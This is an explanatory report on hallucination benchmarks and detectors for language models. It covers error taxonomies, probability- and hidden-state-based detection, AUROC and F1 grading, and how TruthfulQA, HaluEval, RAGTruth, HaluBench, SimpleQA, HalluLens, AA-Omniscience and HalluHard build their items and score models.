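# Hallucination benchmarks for language models and the detection methods based on meaning and hidden states

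## What is a hallucination, and how does a benchmark differ from a detector?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false, or that the source supplied to the model does not support. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the word to computer vision, where it first had the favourable sense of filling in detail that an image lacks. In text, a hallucination is a fault, and it can be dangerous. A hallucinated summary of a patient's record, for example, could put the patient at risk. Fluency makes hallucinations hard to spot. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) points out that early language models often produced plain nonsense,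 which readers noticed at once, whereas current models' false sentences read as smoothly as their true ones.

Researchers use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare models or methods. A detector scores how likely a single answer is to be hallucinated.

### Errors against the world and errors against a source

Factuality is agreement with the world, and faithfulness is agreement with a supplied source. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of each kind of failure. In the first, a user asks for Thomas Edison's main contributions, and the model credits him with the first practical telephone. This is a factuality error because Alexander Graham Bell invented the telephone. In the second, a user asks for a summary of a passage that places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central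 Africa, and the model's summary places it in "the mountain ranges of central Africa". This is a faithfulness error, which a reader can catch by comparing the summary with the passage, without knowing any geography.

Huang and colleagues define faithfulness more broadly, so that disobeyed instructions and internal contradictions also count as faithfulness hallucinations. If a user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies that the capital is Paris, they classify the reply as a faithfulness hallucination even though it is true.

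A summary can also be factual without being faithful to its source, as when it adds a true fact that the source doesn't contain. If the source is mistaken, a summary that repeats it accurately is faithful but not factual.

An older way of classifying hallucinations comes from work on summarisation and translation, where there is always a source to check against. An intrinsic error contradicts the source, while an extrinsic error can't be confirmed or refuted from it. Ji and colleagues give an example of an intrinsic error in which an article states that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the summary gives the year as 2021. In their extrinsic example, the summary states that China is already running trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, but the article never mentions China.

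An extrinsic hallucination adds information that is not in the source, but that information can be true. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) give the example of a system that added "2016" to a sentence about the London mayoral election. The year was correct, although the article did not mention it. To find out how often such additions were correct, they asked trained annotators to check single-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. More than 70 per cent of the summaries contained a hallucination, most of the hallucinations were extrinsic, and over 90 per cent of the extrinsic ones were false. For those systems, absence from the source was therefore a fairly good sign that a claim was false. It may be a less reliable sign for later models, because the systems pretrained on large amounts of text already had the highest share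 of true additions.

Even the older distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations is unclear in some cases. One summary in the same study calls Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London, which the article does not confirm. Maynez and colleagues class this error as intrinsic because the summary misuses people and offices that the article mentions. Ji and colleagues define intrinsic hallucinations as contradicting the source, so under their definition the error could equally be extrinsic. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the overlap between classification schemes as a sign that the field has not settled its categories.

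Researchers also disagree about what an answer given without any source should be consistent with. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) choose the training data. They redefine an extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with that data, and treat falsehood separately, as a matter of factuality. Huang and colleagues give the claim that Edison invented the light bulb as an example of a misconception that models pick up from their training text. A model that repeats it is hallucinating under Huang and colleagues' definition but not under Bang and colleagues', because it has reproduced its data correctly. Bang and colleagues' standard stays fixed as the world changes, but outsiders can rarely inspect a large model's training data, and Bang and colleagues themselves have to assume that it includes Wikipedia. This report uses the broader definition, which is easier to apply and counts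 a false answer as a hallucination wherever the falsehood came from. Researchers also dispute whether an error must be confident to count. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) found that only 35 per cent of the papers they audited define hallucination as a confident or plausible error.

### Three tasks under one name

"Hallucination evaluation" can mean three different jobs, and success at one of them is no guarantee of success at another.

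The most familiar kind of benchmark measures how often a model hallucinates. The model answers many questions, a grader compares the answers with a key, and the result is an overall rate for the model. One HalluLens task consists of 5,000 short questions drawn from Wikipedia. Bang and colleagues count abstentions (replies that decline to answer or say the model does not know) separately from wrong answers, since an accuracy score would lump the two together. GPT-4o abstained on about 4 per cent of the questions and answered 45 per cent of the rest wrongly. Unlike most benchmarks, HalluLens generates new questions for each evaluation, using the same procedure each time, to keep them out of future training data.

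A second kind of benchmark tests whether a model can recognise hallucinations in text it is given. HaluEval, as Huang and colleagues describe it, has 5,000 general user queries and 30,000 task-specific samples. The model under test must label the accompanying text as hallucinated or not, and its score is the accuracy of those labels. The score doesn't measure how often the model makes errors in its own answers, so a model could score well and still make many.

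A detector helps someone who has just received an answer decide whether to believe it when there is no answer key to check it against. An early example, *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), draws 20 further answers to the same prompt and checks whether each sentence of the original answer agrees with them. The reasoning is that facts well represented in training should recur across the answers, while invented ones should vary.

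A detector can run without reference answers, but its makers need them to test it. Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 biographical and similar articles in the style of Wikipedia, then labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand as accurate, partly wrong or wholly invented. The detector has no access to these labels, which are used only to grade its scores afterwards. Other researchers have since graded their own detectors on the same sentences. A hallucination benchmark may therefore rank models by their error rates, or detectors by how well they pick out errors that people have already marked.

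### What a detector can read

Detectors differ in which parts of the model's computation they use. Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every step the model computes a new probability for each token in its vocabulary, so one answer produces a sequence of these sets of probabilities (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025, *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*). Manakul and colleagues explain why these probabilities might help show whether a statement is true. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model trained on many mentions of Messi will put most of the probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", the probability spreads over many professions, and whichever one the model writes is likely to be wrong. A simple detector takes the negative logarithm of each token's probability and either averages these values over the sentence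 or keeps only the largest. A token with probability 0.9 contributes about 0.1 and a token with probability 0.05 contributes about 3, so a single improbable token can raise the score noticeably.

The software usually draws each token at random, in proportion to the tokens' probabilities. This is called sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers differ. If the model gives token i a raw score z_i, then at temperature T its probability is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j. For example, if three candidate tokens have raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, the top token has a 67 per cent chance at temperature 1, 87 per cent at temperature 0.5 and 51 per cent at temperature 2. By convention, temperature 0 means always choosing the most likely token. Manakul and colleagues produced the answer they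 wanted to check at temperature 0 and the 20 comparison answers at temperature 1. High temperatures make rare tokens more likely, which, as Huang and colleagues note, raises the risk of hallucination.

A language model turns incoming tokens into output probabilities through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a vector, or list of numbers, for every token and passes on a revised one. The vector that the model computes for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. The model computes the probabilities from the final layer's vector. Several of the summarisers in Maynez and colleagues' study had 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. Wilson and Akrout (2026) give 4,096 numbers per token for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 in *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction*.

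Researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as correctness from hidden states, because no one can tell whether an answer is true by looking at 4,096 numbers. In the simplest version, they collect labelled answers, record a hidden state h for each, and fit a weight for every entry of h so that the weighted sum is high for hallucinated answers and low for correct ones. The language model stays unchanged. Manakul and colleagues cite an early example by Azaria and Mitchell (2023), who trained a small neural network on a model's hidden states to predict whether a sentence was true. They also note that this method needs labelled examples and access to the hidden states, requirements that apply to probes in general.

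Detectors are usually sorted by how much access to the model they need. In Wilson and Akrout's scheme, a black-box detector uses only the model's text, a gray-box detector also uses token probabilities, and a white-box detector also uses internal signals such as hidden states. White-box methods are mostly practical for people who run the model on their own machines. Companies that sell online access to a model may or may not release its token probabilities. Probabilities from a different, open model are a poor substitute. When Manakul and colleagues used LLaMA to estimate probabilities for GPT-3's sentences, the results were noticeably worse than with GPT-3's own probabilities.

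Whether a detector is black-box depends on its access to the model that wrote the answer. Wilson and Akrout's detector is black-box even though it computes hidden states, because it gets them by feeding the finished text through a second model. The labels also vary between papers. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) uses only two levels and classifies the method of Farquhar and colleagues (2024) as white-box, although that method compares the meanings of sampled answers and uses no hidden states.

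### How AUROC grades a detector

Most studies grade a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5, and one that scores every hallucinated answer above every correct one gets 1.

Suppose a detector has scored five answers. Two are wrong, with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three are right, with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Matching each wrong answer with each right one makes six pairs. The wrong answer at 0.9 scores higher than all three right ones. The wrong answer at 0.4 scores higher than those at 0.3 and 0.1 but not the one at 0.6. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

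That figure describes an ordering. To act on the scores, someone has to choose a threshold and flag every answer at or above it, and the same five scores allow quite different choices:

| Threshold | Wrong answers caught | Right answers flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.35 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

The AUROC is 0.83 in every row, while the false-alarm rate ranges from zero to two thirds. The "curve" in the name plots the share of wrong answers caught against the share of right answers flagged, for every possible threshold. Here the curve rises in steps, and the area under it is 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1, which is again 5/6. The scores don't have to be probabilities. Halving all five leaves the AUROC at 0.83, but a threshold of 0.5 then flags nothing.

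Wilson and Akrout draw their curves by sweeping the threshold. They also report balanced accuracy and F1, which combines the share of errors a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Each of these measures depends on a single threshold, and they report it at the threshold that gives the highest value. Finding that threshold takes labelled answers, which a user checking one new answer does not have.

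Two detectors with the same AUROC can also suit different purposes. For example, two detectors might each rank two wrong answers and four right ones from the highest score to the lowest. Detector A's order is wrong, right, right, wrong, right, right, and Detector B's is right, wrong, wrong, right, right, right. Each puts six of the eight wrong-right pairs in the correct order, for an AUROC of 0.75. Detector A can catch one error without any false alarms, but needs two false alarms to catch both. Detector B can catch both errors with one false alarm, but can't catch either without it.

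AUROC also doesn't account for how common hallucinations are, which affects how often a detector's flags are correct. Suppose that, at a given threshold, a detector catches 80 per cent of wrong answers and flags 10 per cent of right ones. In Manakul and colleagues' articles, 73 per cent of the sentences contained something false, and on such material about 96 per cent of the flags would be correct. If only 5 per cent of answers were wrong, about 30 per cent of the flags would be correct. Manakul and colleagues report a different measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which changes with the share of errors. Guessing scores 73 out of 100 on their sentences by that measure, so the 83 they obtained from GPT-3's token probabilities is only 10 points better than guessing.

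## Which benchmarks supply answers already labelled as right or hallucinated?

Manakul and colleagues labelled their own test sentences, but many researchers test on answers that someone else has labelled. TruthfulQA, HaluEval, RAGTruth and HaluBench are four well-known collections of such answers, and they differ most in where their wrong answers came from. Some wrong answers are mistakes that a model made while trying to answer properly, and others were deliberately written to be false, either by the benchmark's creators or by a model they instructed.

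### False answers written by people

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built *TruthfulQA* to test whether models repeat popular misconceptions. They use the term "imitative falsehoods" for false statements that a model produces because they are likely in its training text. For example, they asked four sizes of GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest replied only that you smash a mirror, while the largest said that you will have seven years of bad luck.

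Lin and colleagues wrote all 817 questions themselves, in 38 categories that include health, law and conspiracies. They began with questions that some people would get wrong, tried them on the largest GPT-3, and threw out those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without trying them on the model. For each question they also wrote sets of true and false answers and cited a source, such as a Wikipedia page. The people who wrote the answers also labelled them, and each label applies to a whole answer.

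Two outside researchers tested the labels. One saw 100 questions, each with a true and a false answer, and disagreed with Lin and colleagues about 7 per cent of them. The other answered 250 questions with internet access, and Lin and colleagues marked 6 per cent of the answers false. They suspect that both researchers made some mistakes, partly for lack of time.

In the main task, a model writes its own answer and people judge whether it is true. "No comment" counts as true, so a model that always gave this answer would score 100 per cent. Lin and colleagues therefore also judge whether each answer is informative. The best model in 2021 was the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness. It gave true answers to 58 per cent of the questions, but only 21 per cent of its answers were both true and informative. The human participant scored 94 and 87 per cent on the same measures.

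Human judging is expensive, so Lin and colleagues also trained a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers. Its grades matched the human grades on 90 to 96 per cent of answers from models not used in its training.

TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice task, in which the model doesn't write an answer. The software computes the probability that the model gives to each reference answer, then divides the total for the true answers by the total for all answers. If two true answers have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, and two false ones have 0.06 and 0.01, the score for that question is 0.03/0.10, or 0.3. No model tested in 2021 did significantly better than guessing.

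In 2021, larger models tended to be less truthful on TruthfulQA, and the largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17 per cent less truthful than one 60 times smaller. By January 2025, the highest scorers were often the most capable models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025, *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*). *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6 per cent on the old multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Evans, Chua and Lin then introduced a version with two options per question.

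### False answers that ChatGPT wrote on request

ChatGPT wrote most of the wrong answers in *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023). The benchmark includes 30,000 automatically generated task-specific samples, with 10,000 each for question answering, dialogue and summarisation.

Li and colleagues took questions from HotpotQA, conversations from OpenDialKG and news articles from CNN/Daily Mail, existing datasets that already included a right answer for each item. They gave ChatGPT each item with its answer and any background text, and asked for a false version of the answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". The instructions listed specific kinds of error, with worked examples.

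To write a false answer for question answering, ChatGPT could contradict the background passage, misunderstand the question, answer too generally or too specifically, or draw a wrong inference. In one example, the Midland Trail is US Highway 60 in the passage and US Highway 70 in the false answer. The false answer could be at most about five words longer than the right one.

For dialogue, ChatGPT had to replace a correct name with a similar one, a dissimilar one, or one of a different type. In the worked example, Steven Spielberg replaces Christopher Nolan as director of *The Dark Knight*. For summaries, ChatGPT could add a true detail that the article does not support, invent a false one, or contradict the article.

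ChatGPT wrote two false versions of each answer, one from a single prompt containing all the instructions and the other from instructions given piece by piece over a conversation. Another prompt then asked ChatGPT to choose the better version. The worked example in this prompt showed a right answer being chosen over a false one. The real pairs contained two false answers, so Li and colleagues expected ChatGPT to pick the more plausible one, which would be harder to detect.

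In one finished item, the question is which political party the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972 belonged to. The right answer is "Conservative", and the hallucinated answer is "Labour Party".

Each of these answers is labelled as hallucinated because Li and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a false one. They acknowledge that the quality of the samples depends on how well ChatGPT followed complicated instructions, and that the samples still need quality control. One concern is that, among the 10,000 answers to questions labelled as hallucinated, 5,102 belong to the type that is too general or too specific, and such an answer can still be true. For example, "A US highway" would be a poor but true answer to the Midland Trail question.

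For each item in the original test, the software randomly picks either the right answer or the hallucinated one, and the model must reply "Yes" or "No" to whether that answer contains a hallucination. Guessing gives an accuracy of about 50 per cent. The prompt includes the article when the model judges a summary, but no background passage when it judges an answer to a question, so there the model has to rely on its own knowledge.

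ChatGPT correctly classified 62.6 per cent of the answers to questions, 72.4 per cent of the dialogue replies and 58.5 per cent of the summaries. When Li and colleagues supplied relevant facts from Wikipedia, its score on question answering rose to 76.8 per cent. Asking it instead to write out its reasoning lowered the score to 59.6 per cent. Their breakdown of its mistakes by type is less reliable, because they report that ChatGPT missed 3,106 summaries containing a true but unsupported detail, but that they generated only 2,614 such summaries.

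Some of the lowest scores probably reflect formatting more than judgement. Alpaca, a small open model, scored 6.7 per cent on question answering, probably because many of its replies contained no usable "Yes" or "No". Li and colleagues suggest that models do badly because the false answers look so much like the right ones, but that should push a score towards 50 per cent rather than zero. Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024), in *Lynx*, later found that Llama-2-13B-Chat scored 3.3 per cent on their own benchmark because it did not follow the reply format they asked for. After fine-tuning, it scored 77.8 per cent.

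HaluEval's items have found other uses too, and Ye and colleagues (2024) turned some of them into multiple-choice questions.

### Errors that models made in ordinary use

The other 5,000 samples in HaluEval are replies that ChatGPT gave to general requests, such as one for the oldest photo of a cat, without being asked for a false answer. Li and colleagues drew three replies to each of 52,000 requests and kept the 5,000 requests whose replies were least alike, reasoning that hallucinations tend to appear where replies diverge. Three people labelled each reply, marked any hallucinated passages, and settled disagreements by majority vote. Their agreement was high, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

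The labellers found hallucinations in 977 of the 5,000 replies, or 19.5 per cent. This figure probably overstates how often ChatGPT hallucinated in general, because Li and colleagues kept the requests on which its replies varied most. Accuracy is also hard to interpret, because a judge that replied "No" every time would be right about 80.5 per cent of the time. ChatGPT's accuracy as a judge on this part was 79.4 per cent in Li and colleagues' main results, but 86.2 per cent in another table in the same paper.

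*RAGTruth* consists entirely of answers from ordinary use of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant documents and puts them in the prompt for the model to use. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave 2,965 tasks to six models, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2, and collected one response from each model to each task, for a total of 17,790. The tasks were 989 everyday questions with three retrieved passages each, 1,033 requests to describe a restaurant or nightlife business from Yelp data, and 943 news articles to summarise.

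Two annotators read each response and marked the spans of text that the source contradicted or did not support. They agreed 91.8 per cent of the time on whether a response contained a hallucination, but only 78.8 per cent on the spans. A third review settled large differences. The annotators also recorded whether each span conflicted with the source or added baseless information, and whether the error was evident or subtle. For example, one response about ultrasound scans recommends 20 to 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures. The source gives that range for good pictures and 24 to 30 weeks for the best ones, so the annotators labelled the error an evident conflict.

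Because RAGTruth measures faithfulness to the source, Niu and colleagues also mark details that may be true but are missing from it. They tag these separately so that other researchers can treat them differently.

Overall, 43 per cent of the responses contained a hallucination, but the rate varied by task and model. It was 69 per cent for business descriptions and 29 per cent for answers to questions. GPT-4 hallucinated in 406 of its 2,965 responses, and Mistral-7B in 1,953.

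Niu and colleagues set aside 450 RAGTruth tasks to test detectors. They scored each detector by F1, which is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision (the share of flags that are correct) and R is recall (the share of hallucinated responses caught). GPT-4-turbo, prompted to look for hallucinations, caught 97.9 per cent of the hallucinated responses, but only 46.9 per cent of its flags were correct, which gives an F1 of 63.4 per cent. On the business descriptions, its recall was 100 per cent and its precision was 64.3 per cent, roughly what a detector would get by flagging every description. Llama-2-13B, a much smaller model, reached an F1 of 78.7 per cent after training on the rest of RAGTruth. Both models scored lower at finding the exact hallucinated spans, with 52.7 per cent for the trained Llama-2-13B and 28.3 per cent for GPT-4-turbo.

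The human labels may have missed many errors. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares them with a revised set, which differs in 1,546 cases. In 676 of these, the original annotators marked nothing, but the revised labels include at least one hallucinated span. In one example, the source reports that 100 people fell ill, 95 passengers and five crew, but the model wrote that 100 passengers and five crew did.

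Another limit is that each label applies to a single response. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) notes that the models generated their responses at a temperature above zero, so a model that hallucinated in the recorded response might avoid the error on most other attempts. The paper also recommends reporting results separately for each task, because business descriptions contain far more hallucinations than the other responses and a detector could raise its overall score just by identifying the task.

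RAGTruth's fixed set of responses also limits researchers to old models. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) tests only a Mistral model and two Llama models for this reason. *LEMON* (2026) adds responses from Mistral-Nemo-12B and two Qwen2.5 models, but a larger Qwen model labelled them. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) had recent Llama and Qwen models write new answers to items from TruthfulQA, HaluEval and RAGTruth, and used GPT-4o-mini to label them. They describe HaluEval's question-answering part as having human annotations, although in the original benchmark people labelled only the 5,000 general replies. A recent score on one of these benchmarks may therefore use neither its original answers nor its original labels.

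### How HaluBench combines the two kinds of error

Ravi and colleagues built HaluBench to test Lynx, a judge model that checks whether answers are faithful to supplied documents. Its roughly 15,000 items come from six existing datasets, and each has a passage, a question, an answer and a label for the whole answer.

Four of those datasets (DROP, FinanceBench, COVID-QA and PubMedQA) contained no unfaithful answers. Ravi and colleagues took 500 right answers from each and had GPT-4o alter another 500. They gave GPT-4o the question, the right answer and the evidence, and asked it how to change the answer "subtly such that it would be wrong". In one DROP item about an American football game, Kansas City kicked a 42-yard field goal and the Rams kicked a 41-yard one, but the altered answer says the Rams had the longest kick. Expert annotators reviewed 50 items from each of the four datasets, with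 an agreement of 0.94. Ravi and colleagues also labelled all the FinanceBench items by hand.

HaluBench also includes 10,000 question-answering items from HaluEval, whose false answers ChatGPT wrote on request, and 900 responses from RAGTruth, 160 of which contain hallucinations. Those 160 are the only errors from ordinary use among HaluBench's roughly 14,900 items.

Two later papers describe HaluBench in ways that conflict with Ravi and colleagues' own account. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) describes its answers as freely generated and labelled by a judge model, but according to Ravi and colleagues, almost none of the wrong answers were freely generated. *HalluClean* (2025), which uses the COVID-QA, PubMedQA and FinanceBench items, refers to human-annotated labels, but of those three datasets, their account supports this only for FinanceBench.

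The correction changes what some results mean. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that all 22 of their detectors had an AUROC between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, while two trained probes reached about 0.91 on HaluBench. They treat both benchmarks as tests on errors that models made without being asked to. A random sample of HaluBench would contain very few such errors, so the 0.91 mainly reflects how well the probes recognise false answers that another model was asked to write.

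The two kinds of error may differ because a model that hallucinates in ordinary use may not have the right answer, whereas GPT-4o had it in its prompt when it wrote the false one. GPT-4o's false answers could therefore lack any signs of uncertainty that accompany natural errors. Niu and colleagues warn that artificial hallucinations can differ substantially from natural ones, and Lynx's training offers some evidence for this. Half of its training examples had answers altered to be false. Training raised the accuracy of the underlying model, Llama-3-70B, from 69.4 to 86.4 per cent on DROP, but lowered it from 83.8 to 80.2 per cent on the RAGTruth responses. Adding 2,000 training examples from RAGTruth raised accuracy on those responses to 85.8 per cent. The evidence is weak because the fall amounts to only about 32 of the 900 responses.

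The RAGTruth responses also show that accuracy can mislead when few answers are wrong. A judge that passed all 900 would be right 82.2 per cent of the time, better than Lynx's 80.2 per cent and only slightly worse than GPT-4o's 84.3. Averaged over the six datasets, Lynx scored 87.4 per cent and GPT-4o 86.5. Lynx led most clearly on DROP, COVID-QA and PubMedQA, which had all supplied training examples. GPT-4o did better on FinanceBench, which had supplied none.

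Newer results on the same datasets are mixed. *From Detection to Diagnosis* (2026) reports that the smaller, 8-billion-parameter Lynx averages 81.6 per cent accuracy on HaluBench's six sources and one further summarisation set, close to the 82.9 per cent that Ravi and colleagues reported for it on HaluBench. In *HalluClean*, GPT-4o-mini reaches 64.0 per cent over three of the sources and exactly 50 per cent on FinanceBench, which is no better than guessing if right and wrong answers are equally common.

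The table lists the two parts of HaluEval separately, because their wrong answers have different origins.

| Benchmark | Who or what wrote the wrong answers | Where the labels came from | Unit labelled | Size | Original measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Lin and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Whole answer | 817 questions, each with true and false answers | Share of answers that are true, and share that are informative; in multiple choice, the true answers' share of the probability |
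| HaluEval, automatic part | ChatGPT, on request | The request for a false answer | Whole answer, reply or summary | 30,000 items, each with a right and a false version | Accuracy |
| HaluEval, human-labelled part | ChatGPT, in ordinary use | Three people per reply | Whole reply, with spans marked | 5,000 replies | Accuracy |
| RAGTruth | Six models, in ordinary use | Two people per response, with a third review of large differences | Span | 17,790 responses | Precision, recall and F1, for responses and for spans |
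| HaluBench | GPT-4o and ChatGPT, on request, apart from 160 errors from ordinary use | Mostly the request for a false answer; people for FinanceBench and RAGTruth | Whole answer | About 14,900 items | Accuracy |

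## Which benchmarks make a model answer and count its errors?

To find out how often a current model hallucinates, researchers have to ask it questions and grade what it writes, rather than rely on answers labelled in advance. The error rate depends on what they count as one error (a wrong answer, a false claim or a whole faulty reply) and on how they treat questions the model declines to answer.

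### Short questions with one right answer

The simplest test of this kind is SimpleQA, which Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2024. It has 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. A judge model marks every reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one over all questions and one over those the model attempted. If a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and abstains on 30, the two accuracies are 40 and 57 per cent, and the score is 47 per cent.

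An estimated 3 per cent of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong. In 2025, Haas and colleagues at Google published SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 of the questions. They corrected faulty answers, removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics and kept the same kind of score. SimpleQA is now too easy for a model that can search the web. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) cite an accuracy of 95.1 per cent for GPT-5 with search in *HALLUHARD*, and the faulty reference answers leave little room for improvement beyond that. Without search, SimpleQA still tests what a model remembers.

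PreciseWikiQA, the short-answer task in HalluLens, has 5,000 questions drawn from Wikipedia. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters first judges whether each reply is a refusal and then whether the answer is right. Bang and colleagues found these judgements about 96 per cent accurate. They report the share of questions refused, the share of all questions answered correctly, and a hallucination rate, which is the share of attempted questions answered wrongly. They call the refusals false refusals because they assume that every model was trained on Wikipedia and should be able to answer.

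The models rank differently on these measures. GPT-4o answered 53 per cent of all the questions correctly, the most of the 13 models. Llama-3.1-405B answered 32 per cent correctly, but it refused 57 per cent and was wrong on 27 per cent of its attempts, the lowest hallucination rate in the test. As a share of all the questions, GPT-4o was wrong on about 43 per cent and Llama on about 12 per cent. If each wrong answer cancelled out a right one, Llama would score 20 points and GPT-4o 9.

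AA-Omniscience uses exactly that rule. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and discarded those that were ambiguous or too easy. The models have no search tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorts the replies into c correct, p partially correct, i incorrect and a abstentions. The main score, the Omniscience Index, is

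100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a),

so it runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones gets 0.

Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, but unlike HalluLens, they define it as i / (p + i + a), the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get right. In the earlier example of 40 right answers, 30 wrong ones and 30 abstentions, the rate is 43 per cent by the HalluLens formula and 50 per cent by the AA-Omniscience formula.

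In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with a score of 4.8. Its accuracy was 36 per cent, but it made fewer errors than GPT-5 and Grok 4, which both had the highest accuracy, 39 per cent, and had hallucination rates of 81 and 64 per cent respectively.

Scores have risen a long way since then. By 24 April 2026, the highest accuracy was 57 per cent, for GPT-5.5, and the lowest hallucination rate was 17 per cent, for a version of Grok 4.20, according to Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the benchmark. In October 2026 it removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so newer figures are not directly comparable with older ones. On 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed these leaders:

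| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score (the renamed index) | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

Claude Fable 5.1 also had the highest accuracy, at 68 per cent. Since its net score was 46, it must have answered about 22 per cent of the questions wrongly, which is roughly 69 per cent of those it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's figures imply that it got about 59 per cent right and only 5 per cent wrong. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate but was not among the top three by net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. The choice of model therefore depends on whether a user wants as many questions answered as possible or wants to avoid errors.

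Part of the question set is public, so a model could have seen it in training. Any such exposure doesn't seem to have helped much, since the average net scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points across 86 models.

### Long answers checked one fact at a time

A biography or an explanation can contain dozens of statements, some true and some false, so a single label for the whole text cannot show how much of it is accurate. FActScore (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) grades each statement separately. In the original test, models wrote biographies, and graders checked them against Wikipedia. A language model splits each text into atomic facts, short statements that each make one claim, and a grader checks whether the source supports each one. A text's score is the fraction of its facts that the source supports, and a model's score is the average over its texts, excluding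 any it declined to write.

Bang and colleagues use a similar procedure in LongWiki, the second HalluLens task. In their example, a sentence describes the Japanese Empress's flag as having a chrysanthemum design on a white background. The sentence is split into two claims, one about the chrysanthemum and one about the background. If only one were supported, the sentence would score 0.5.

A model can raise its precision, the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports, by writing less. LongWiki therefore takes the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is the number of supported claims divided by 32, capped at 1. An answer with eight claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.25, so it scores 0.40. An answer with 40 claims, 30 of them supported, has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.94, so it scores 0.83. Claude 3 Haiku had a precision of 65 per cent and Claude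 3 Sonnet 57 per cent, but their combined scores were almost the same, at about 58.5 per cent, because Sonnet made more supported claims.

These figures are less exact than they look, because people agreed with the automatic verdicts on only 76.8 per cent of claims. Such systems can make errors when the judge model is given incomplete evidence. Fan and colleagues point out that SAFE, a widely used fact-checker, uses only the short snippets that a search engine returns. It can therefore reject a true claim when the supporting passage is further down the page.

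### HalluHard's conversations with citations

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to resemble how people use chatbots and to stay difficult for models with web search. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After the model answers an opening question, a second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, reading the conversation so far before each one. Each conversation therefore contains three answers. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

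Outside programming, the judge system picks out claims that come with a citation, searches the web for evidence and opens the cited pages, including PDFs. It then checks whether the reference is correct and whether the source supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination, and the hallucination rate is

hallucinated claims / claims that could be checked.

In one example from their paper, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper but described its questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", whereas SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time. Without the second check, a judge would have accepted the claim because the cited paper exists.

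Programming answers rarely cite anything, and a function that looks invented may be defined elsewhere in the same reply. The judge therefore reads each reply as a whole and looks for packages, imports or function calls that do not exist. A reply with even one invented function counts as hallucinated, and the hallucination rate is the share of such replies.

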